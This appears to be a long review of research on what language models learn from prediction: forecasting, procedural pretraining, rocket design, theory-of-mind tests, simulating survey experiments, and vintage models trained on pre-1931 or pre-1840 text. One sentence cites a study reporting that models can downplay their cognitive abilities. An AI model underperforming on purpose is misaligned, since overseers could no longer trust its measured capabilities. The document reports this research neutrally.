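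They then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so a grid might read "falls", "Chev", "2010". The model still solved 44 puzzles on average, which memorised solutions can't easily explain, since nobody had written the puzzles that way. But the score fell by almost half, so the model's skill depended partly on familiar symbols. OpenAI had also post-trained text-davinci-003. Google's PaLM solved 42 puzzles with ordinary digits, but on a simpler set of made-up sequence puzzles it scored 74%, close to the OpenAI model's 75%.

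The same models could continue a sine wave, and larger ones did so more accurately. In a control task called CartPole, the model has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Mirchandani and colleagues gave each model a record of earlier attempts with their scores, starting with 100 random ones, and asked for moves that would earn a higher score. Over the next 100 attempts the models kept the pole up for longer on average, and the best model found a rocking motion that worked. But random pushing is easy to beat, and CartPole is among the easiest problems in control. The models also needed numbers formatted so that their tokenizer would not split them awkwardly, and they were too slow and expensive for most real robots. Improving on a list of scored attempts shows that a model can pick up a pattern in numbers, but it doesn't show that the model knows how carts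 and poles behave.

### Forecasting without training

Number series allow a stronger comparison because statisticians have spent decades developing methods to forecast them. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote series such as monthly airline passengers as strings of digits and had GPT-3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 continue them. They sampled about 20 continuations and took the median as the forecast. They compared these forecasts with those of other methods, including ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts from recent values and recent errors, and several neural networks trained on each series.

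On three collections of series, the language models had the lowest or second-lowest average error. They did even better on measures that score the whole spread of a forecast, beating every other method on a collection of eight series. GPT-3 had probably seen the airline passengers series, a classic example that appears all over the web, but Gruver and colleagues also got good results on series that the models could not have seen.

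Gruver and colleagues attribute the success to two habits learned from text, neither of which requires an understanding of why people fly more in summer. Language models tend to repeat themselves, which is a fault in prose but helps them forecast a series with a yearly cycle. They also favour continuations that follow a simple rule. When the researchers fitted formulas of different complexity to a noisy curve, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to those that balanced accuracy with simplicity.

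Post-training seems to damage the ability. The chat versions of Llama 2 mostly forecast worse than their base models, and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, though partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4 was also worse at naming the function behind a series than at continuing it. The frontier models that knew Newton's law but failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers had a similar gap between stating a rule and using it. Later researchers have been more cautious about the method's practical value. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) notes that zero-shot forecasts may be worse than those from fine-tuned models, especially on specialised series.

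### Procedures before text

Transfer also works in the opposite direction, from non-language data to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee (2026) pretrained models on data from neural cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to the states of their neighbours, and in the neural version a small network supplies the update rule. To predict the next state, a model has to infer the rule from the states it has seen so far. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and the models reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times as fast. It also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of good ordinary text.

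In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained first on data from formal languages and simple algorithms, which made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. To reach the same loss, they then needed 55% of the usual amount of web text, 67% of the usual code, or 86% of the usual mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of procedural data improved different algorithmic skills.

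Cellular automata contain no facts about the world, so what carried over must have been some general way of processing sequences. Lee found that the attention layers transferred best, which fits this explanation, since attention moves information between tokens. These studies mostly measure how quickly a model learns to predict text, and an early advantage in small models might disappear in large ones trained on far more data. The same general processing could also help explain the results on images and forecasting. A text model could do well on a number series without using anything it had read about economics or the weather.

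### Designing a rocket

Engineering design needs facts, procedures and a sense of how a change in one part affects the rest. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) gave language models a list of motors and materials, had them specify a complete model rocket, from the shape of the nose to the size of the parachutes, and then simulated each rocket's flight. The rocket had to reach 3,048 metres (10,000 feet) in one task and land at a point 5.65 kilometres away in the other. The models could revise their designs based on the results. A person with several years of experience in student rocket competitions had ten attempts at the same tasks.

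Simonds also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with the simulator's score as the reward. The "unaided" columns give the language models' average without feedback, the person's first attempt, and Qwen's average at the start of training.

| Score out of 100 | Altitude, unaided | Altitude, best | Landing, unaided | Landing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
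| Claude 3.7 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 28.5 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.6 | about 69 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Human expert | 44.3 | 76.6 | 46 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the task | 19 | 80.0 | 2 | 95.6 |

Simonds takes the models' strong first designs for the altitude task as a sign that they had absorbed engineering principles in their general training, but the scoring makes those designs less impressive. Half the points were for altitude and the rest for low cost, a gentle landing, little sideways drift and not breaking. A $200 rocket that barely left the ground, stayed in one piece and landed at 5 metres per second would score 44, about the same as the expert's first attempt. The prompt also included a sample design, the motors' specifications and the scoring code. Claude's average of 62 did require getting some of the way to the target altitude, but the landing task is a better test of design, and the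 models started well behind the expert on it.

Claude 3.7 and o1 both went through extensive post-training, and their developers haven't said whether it included design problems like these, so their unaided scores can't be credited to pretraining alone. Both improved with feedback but stopped improving before they matched the expert's best result, even when Simonds gave them 30 attempts at the altitude task. Much stronger models have appeared since the May 2025 study, so this limit may no longer hold.

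Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from the simulator. It started with almost no points on the landing task and ended with a rocket that came down 12 metres from the target. According to Simonds, about 3,000 simulated designs were enough to beat the expert on both tasks because the model could begin from sensible guesses instead of random ones. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against a model without pretraining, or against an ordinary optimisation program searching the same few dozen settings with the same number of simulations. Such a program might have done as well with no knowledge of rockets. The expert also had only ten attempts, compared with Qwen's thousands. Qwen's best scores were on the tasks it had trained on, so it might do badly with a new target or a different wind.

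The study of language models as simulators came closer to separating the two contributions, because it measured how much reinforcement learning gained from earlier training on prediction. A similar test for engineering would compare models pretrained with and without engineering text, giving each the same simulator and number of attempts. The question of whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or mainly makes existing ones reliable also applies beyond rockets.

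### Is it only recombination?

Hobbyists discuss rocket designs online, motor makers publish thrust data, and the simulator Simonds used has public documentation. A sceptic can fairly object that the model only recombines engineering practice already found in manuals, code and forum threads.

Some of what looks like reasoning in a model's output appears word for word in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches with a model's output. When the open model OLMo correctly solved a problem from a competition for strong high-school students, the tool found some of the model's arithmetic verbatim in the training data. A correct step is therefore weak evidence of calculation, though a match doesn't prove that the model copied the line, since anyone who works out a common sum will write something that already exists.

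Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as recombination. If it means joining remembered passages, the evidence is against the objection, at least for simple procedures. Models solved grid puzzles written in random tokens, and a problem one step longer than any in their training. Cook and colleagues' models could sometimes apply one function to the output of another after learning the two separately. No manual lists the right fin size for a particular motor, wind and landing point, so a good design requires at least some adjustment to those conditions.

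The objection is probably right if recombination includes applying known methods to new cases, but most of what human engineers do is recombination in that sense too. The objection still limits what these tests can show. A model that designs a decent rocket after reading thousands of pages about rockets has not shown that it could work out rocketry from general physics. Models that learn some Python from examples, despite having no code in their training data, are a better test of that kind of ability.

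The written record also has gaps that may matter more in engineering than in mathematics. A textbook can give a complete method for finding a slope, but accounts of a design mostly describe the version that worked and leave out the failed versions and what the designer learned from them. The taxi models trained only on shortest routes had the same gap in their data. Missing records of failure could be one reason Claude 3.7 and o1 made reasonable first designs but then improved more slowly than the expert, though nobody has tested this.

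## Do models learn how people think and behave?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and their beliefs, aims and knowledge affected what they wrote. For a model that predicts text, the writer is therefore another hidden state, like the coin in use or the position on a board. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model can predict the rest well only if it has some idea of what else such a person would believe.

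Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements by a single unnamed author. After Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, a linear probe on its activations partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Because the encyclopedia contradicted itself, the network could not learn one consistent set of beliefs from it, but it could imitate each type of author.

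Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and others trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable and predicted ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Chess models also estimate the players' skill and play accordingly. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports a similar effect when a model simulates a less able person.

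Calling a writer favourable or unfavourable is a very coarse description. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of beliefs and goals, and gives examples of both success and failure. A GPT-3 model wrote that Pat, a physicist, expects a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Given a prompt in which Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model instead wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first. But the same model contradicted itself in another example, writing that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died and that she had always made it for them.

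### False beliefs about popcorn

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about a character with a false belief, so that a child can't answer correctly by describing the world as it is. In one such story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label.

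In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. For what she believes is in it, the model gave "chocolate" 99%. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed the story so that Sam no longer had a reason to believe the label:

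| Change to the story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If someone gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, they have probably memorised the small ones. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-3.5's failure, because its answers about the transparent bag depended on the wording. When the last sentence was about what Sam is delighted to have found and loves eating, the model gave popcorn, the correct answer, a probability of 58%.

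In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find out why models get it wrong. They concluded that models often fail to make the ordinary inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This makes the failure look less like an inability to represent beliefs. But it is still a serious gap, because working out what people believe depends heavily on working out what they can see.

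### Why famous stories are a special problem

Psychologists have used these tests for more than 40 years, so the web contains many copies of the stories and explanations of the answers. Rewording the stories only partly prevents a model from relying on text it has already seen. Unlike new sums, which have new answers, new stories about a moved object almost always end with the character looking where the object used to be. A model could learn that pattern and pass a new test without considering anyone's beliefs.

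Ullman tested for this with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Both men later return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, even though Mark had moved it himself.

In Kosinski's 2024 version of the study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. They included control stories in which the character knows the truth, to catch a model that always names the object's old location. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes as comparable to the performance of six-year-old children.

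*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and others, 2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it, while Llama 2 did better than people. Further tests showed that GPT-4 could infer that the speaker didn't know but avoided committing to an answer, while Llama 2 seemed to do well because it tended to assume that speakers were ignorant, whatever the story. GPT-4's caution may well come from post-training, so even a failure on these tests can be misleading about what a model learned from prediction.

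Newer tests are much harder. Sclar and others generated stories in which characters come and go, move objects and tell one another things, then searched for the stories that were hardest for models. GPT-4o scored 9% on these and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. These scores are worst cases, and adults sometimes fail altered stories too. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions across 46 kinds of task, and performance still varied widely between abilities.

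### What happens inside a model during a false-belief story

Researchers can also look for the character's belief in the model's activations, as they did for the Othello board. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice looks away or keeps watching while someone moves an object.

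Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. For each of the 1,920 heads, Sahin and colleagues took the head's output at the end of the first story, inserted it into the same place in the second, and measured how much the answer changed. When the stories differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, the heads with the largest effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A largely separate group, in layers 36 to 46, mattered when the stories differed only in the right answer. When both differed, each head's effect was very close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98).

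The first group of heads mattered for more than beliefs. Nearly the same heads mattered for stories about a photograph of a scene that later changes, and for Python code, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values when `a` changes and `b = a` does not. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

Sahin and colleagues then edited 22 of these heads by adding a signal, the average difference between the heads' activations in out-of-date and up-to-date cases. On the belief stories, a signal calculated from photographs shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for one calculated from the belief stories themselves and 15.6 for one from code. Transfer to code was weaker, with the belief signal having only 36% of the effect of code's own. In a further edit, removing the signal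 before it reached the later heads shifted their attention from the object's old location to its current one, and adding it did the reverse. This suggests that the signal affects which location the later heads attend to.

So the model separates what is true from what Alice believes, and its answer depends on the difference. The same heads also respond to Python variables, which a memorised story about Alice could hardly explain. But the model seems to represent that a record, of any kind, is out of date. People have a brain region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, but Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms for beliefs alone. Their stories used only three settings, and because the model had been instruction-tuned, the study doesn't establish that prediction alone produced these heads.

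### Predicting the results of experiments

The writer of a test story decides what its characters do, but real people often surprise the researchers who study them. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to some randomly chosen respondents. The treatment effect is the difference between their average answer and that of the respondents who didn't see the message.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), collected 70 of these experiments, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. All were preregistered and used nationally representative American samples. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an American, the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many people and subtracted one group's average answer from the other's, just as they would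 with real respondents. The predicted effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. For studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 can't have been recalling those results.

The study has since appeared in *Nature* with a slightly different set of effects. It also covers 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though similar to those of expert forecasters. The lower correlations are unsurprising, since ranking a dozen similar messages is harder than telling a strong kind of treatment from a weak one.

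A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true effect. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions had roughly this error. Combining them with human forecasts gave better results than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends caution even with rankings, because a model can put treatments in order but be unable to distinguish those with similar effects.

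Other studies have found similar strengths. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for a large study of emotion and gender correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and others repeated 154 published psychology experiments on GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Chen and others reached about 78% accuracy on published field experiments, though the model did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West, according to *Simulating Public Opinion*. GPT-4's training data may include reports of many of these published experiments, so they are weaker evidence than Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished ones.

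*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small models on a more international experiment, which tried 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted each person's belief, support for policies and actions, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average error for individuals was 24 to 26 points, close to the 23 or 24 points of simple regressions trained on human responses. But they missed the average treatment effects by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions. Showing the models answers from similar people improved the individual predictions but made most of the estimates of treatment effects worse. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on actions rose from 8 points to 44.

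The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data, and much stronger language models now exist. Hewitt and colleagues mainly measured whether predicted effects rose and fell with real ones, while Li and Ji measured how large the errors were, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

### Models trained on records of behaviour

Nobody had trained these models specifically to predict participants' choices. Binz and others (2024) did so with Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did, and usually better than psychologists' own models of each task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million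 responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies it had not been trained on were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers.

These gains measure how much pretraining left out about how people choose, since a model that already knew this would have gained little from millions of examples. Pretraining probably still helped, because it let the models understand the descriptions of unfamiliar tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring what a language model knows about human behavior by counting the observations a conventional algorithm needs to predict that behavior equally well.

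Hewitt and colleagues' GPT-4 had no such fine-tuning, but it wasn't a base model. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. The largest Qwen model replicated seven, while the smallest failed on six. Instruction tuning was a key factor in the successes, according to the study, so we can't credit all of its results to pretraining.

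### Do models know people, or what people write about them?

A model might predict an experiment's results from common opinion about what persuades people, with no deeper knowledge of how they decide. GPT-4 could have succeeded this way with unpublished studies, whose results it couldn't have recalled. Human forecasters did about as well, and they presumably relied on the same common opinion.

The errors fit this explanation well. In Li and Ji's data, people's belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with what they did about it. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values and beliefs to behaviour. In writing, people often explain their actions by their beliefs, but they rarely record the times they believed something and did nothing. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the treatments to argue the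 opposite case, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern.

Opinion polls give more direct evidence. Some companies now sell surveys of "digital twins", which are models prompted with profiles of real people. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that digital twins came within about two points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, which is constantly polled and discussed. The twins were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The survey company Verasight published the report and may have an interest in the result, but the Pew Research Center also found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences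 between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal, which is what stereotyping would do. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which digital twins also failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they were based on.

If the problem is what people write, models should do worst on groups that write little or are seldom written about. The poor results on field experiments outside the West fit this, but the American evidence is mixed. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic surveys were especially inaccurate for Black adults and Republicans, while the *Nature* study found somewhat better predictions for white and Republican samples. Pew measured opinions, whereas the *Nature* study measured the effects of messages, and a model can be wrong about a group's initial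 opinions but right about how much a message changes them. Republicans also write a great deal, so a shortage of text can't explain Pew's result for them. Post-training could be part of the cause, but testing that would require a comparison with base models.

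## What can a model do in a field that its data never contained?

Researchers can test what a model can do in an unfamiliar field by using vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Python did not exist in 1930, so a model trained only on earlier text can't have memorised any. If it writes a program that works, it must have relied on older knowledge and on whatever the prompt contains. This reasoning holds only if the training text is dated correctly, because a single modern page could contain the answer.

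A new field is rarely new in every respect, though. Long before electronic computers, people wrote about algebra, ciphers and step-by-step instructions, which could help a model with programming. These tests therefore measure how far a model can extend old knowledge to a new field.

### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute, so differences between the two models should come mainly from their training data.

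Levine and colleagues tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct, a measure called pass@100. They ran the test on a series of vintage models and their modern twins, trained with increasing amounts of computing.

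The vintage models did far worse at programming than the modern ones, whose training text included code, but improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, the encoding function turns a letter $p$ into

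$$c=(p+5)\bmod 26$$

For example, if a is number 0, x is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 26, so x becomes c. Talkie copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus, which turns c back into x.

Levine and colleagues think talkie's use of the minus sign suggests that it understands inverse functions. They may be right, since old arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition. But with 100 attempts, an answer that the model gives only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a model that copies an example with small random changes will sometimes produce the right answer. The evidence would be stronger if talkie chose the minus sign much more often than other small changes, and did so only when a problem called for an inverse.

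### Training a 1930 model to fix software

Talkie can do more with code after a lot of extra training. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 4.5% of 446 tasks (about 20) from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python projects. The modern twin solved 5.8% (about 26) after the same fine-tuning.

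In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from scratch only on records of coding agents, and they too could solve programming tasks. A model with 905 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, solved 34 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and one with 22.8 million solved three. This weakens the case that text from before 1931 prepares a model for programming almost as well as the web does.

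The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the training data differed. Still, a model that has read nothing but records of agents at work can evidently learn this skill. Talkie's 4.5% is therefore weak evidence of latent competence. To find out what the old text contributed, someone would have to train a copy of talkie with random weights on the same 100,000 records. The Python test is more informative, even though its results are less impressive, because a model can't learn much from scratch with only a few examples in its prompt.

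### Why vintage models do worse on ordinary tests

Talkie also scores lower than its twin on standard tests of language models, but some of the questions are about things that didn't exist in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half. On basic language understanding and numeracy, the two models did about equally well.

Modern wording also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares old and modern models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The researchers first removed questions on modern topics, then had Claude rewrite about 2,000 of the remaining questions in an older style. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the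 hearth".

| Accuracy on HellaSwag (%) | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in an older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM (up to 1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (up to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (up to 2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (up to 2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics hardly changed Qwen's lead over talkie, but then rewriting the questions in an older style cut it from 15 points to less than 2, mostly because Qwen did worse. The rewritten questions were probably not just harder in general, since the two older vintage models did better on them. A model can therefore score low on a modern benchmark just because the language is unfamiliar.

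Text quality also matters. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training data came from scanned pages, and the software that reads scans makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page, which would ruin the experiment.

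There is also much less old text than web text. TypewriterLM's corpus contains 54 billion tokens, and the model trained on it for about two and a half passes. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They had hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their website still described it as a future release. For now, when a vintage model fails at something, the most likely explanation is often that the model is weak, so the failure is little evidence of what a stronger model could learn from prediction.

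### How later text gets in

A success is just as hard to interpret if the training data contain later text. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect words and phrases from after 1930, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. The current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text may have entered the data because a library recorded the wrong date for a book, or because a modern editor added an introduction or footnotes to an old one.

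TypewriterLM had some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its developers traced these two leaks to a different cause. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year of its first volume, so all the later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter.

One way to look for leaks is to measure how poorly a model predicts descriptions of historical events. The usual measure is bits per byte, the model's total loss on a description in bits divided by the description's length in bytes. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's bits per byte increased for events after its cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports similar increases for other vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, while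 a modern Llama model had about the same bits per byte for events from every period.

A few leaks might not show up in an average, so the researchers also asked the models about individual events. Under strict marking, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The instruction-tuned version of talkie passed for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 later ones. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

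A low score on later events is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier events. Mr. Chatterbox, a vintage model with 340 million parameters, got just one earlier event right under strict marking, so its score on later events would probably be low even if its data contained many of them. If Talkie recalled leaked events as easily as earlier ones, roughly 1.7% of the later events (0.9/53.3) would be in its training data. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear only once in the data and so be harder to recall, or lower, because lenient marking may reward a good guess.

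The same test gives an example of latent knowledge. Talkie's base model passed the strict test for 2.9% of the earlier events, and for 34.5% after post-training. The base model probably had most of that knowledge already but scored low because base models often continue a question without answering it. Some of the knowledge may have come from the encyclopedias used in post-training.

### Building a cutoff for old Chinese

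Dating is harder still for old Chinese texts, because the main open collections don't record when each book was written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840. The first attempt assigned many books to the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu noticed the problem when the model continued a list of emperors' reign names that ended with the one in use in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first character of the next reign's name, which wasn't used until 1851.

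Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, and removed paragraphs containing names that indicated a later date. Nearly all of those names disappeared from the data, but later text without them could remain. A search for other signs of later text found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. These are small exceptions in a final corpus of 12,262 books, but they remain in the training data of the finished model, which has just under a billion parameters.

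To test the model itself, Liu used a year-by-year history compiled between 1914 and 1927. The model needed 0.96 times as many bits per character as a modern Qwen model for events up to 1820, and 1.33 times as many for events after 1840. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.38, whereas the same ratio is about 1 for four other modern models.

This increase doesn't identify the cutoff, because models trained on other collections of old Chinese text also had ratios of 1.09 to 1.20. Liu therefore trained two smaller models on the same data, but added 2.7% more text to one model's data, from later court records and books. The ratio was 1.33 without the added text and 1.16 with it. The two models began to differ at events in the 1820s, where the added records start. This is good evidence that the test results depend on the text about each period in a model's training data. It also suggests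 that the model's knowledge does decline around 1820, two decades before its official cutoff.

But the test measures how much a model has read about a period, so it can miss a small amount of later text. Only one of Liu's tests on the models, the list of reign names, revealed the late material in the first corpus, and none would have detected the remaining exceptions in the second. A few late pages hardly affect a study of historical language, but they matter a great deal when testing whether a model can make a particular discovery, because a single footnote could reveal it.

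### Modern teachers for old models

Training after pretraining can introduce modern influences even if the pretraining corpus is perfectly dated. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar works. They then trained it to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists, which it can't have learned from the old texts.

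TypewriterLM's developers were stricter and built each answer in its fine-tuning data from the words of a single passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers. The base models avoid this problem because they have no fine-tuning, so they are better for testing what a model learned from prediction, but they are harder to question.

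### Could a vintage model discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Such a model would have a lot to work with, since by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly from Newton's predictions. But Einstein published mostly in German, and talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text. Talkie's 1930 cutoff is also too late, because people had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then.

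Michael Hla tried something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and gave it the experimental results that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Hla was sceptical of the outcome, and there are good reasons for caution whatever the model wrote. GPT-1900 is small, and in the test on historical events it passed the strict marking for only 5.6% of those before its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers freely written by modern language models, which were trained on text that covers both theories. Hla's choice of experiments also helped the model, because part of the difficulty in 1900 was knowing which of many puzzling results mattered.

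In 2026, a group of researchers proposed a more careful procedure, the Einstein test. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and gives the AI system a dataset of what people knew before it. The testers explain the problems that scientists of the time were facing, but try not to hint at which facts turned out to be crucial. The system can ask for experiments, and the testers provide the results of any that people could have done at the time. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

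The proposal doesn't specify time limits, how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce, or how to keep later knowledge out of the dataset. It would also be expensive, since each breakthrough needs its own cutoff and therefore its own model. The system could include simulations and other kinds of training, so a pass wouldn't establish what next-token prediction contributed.

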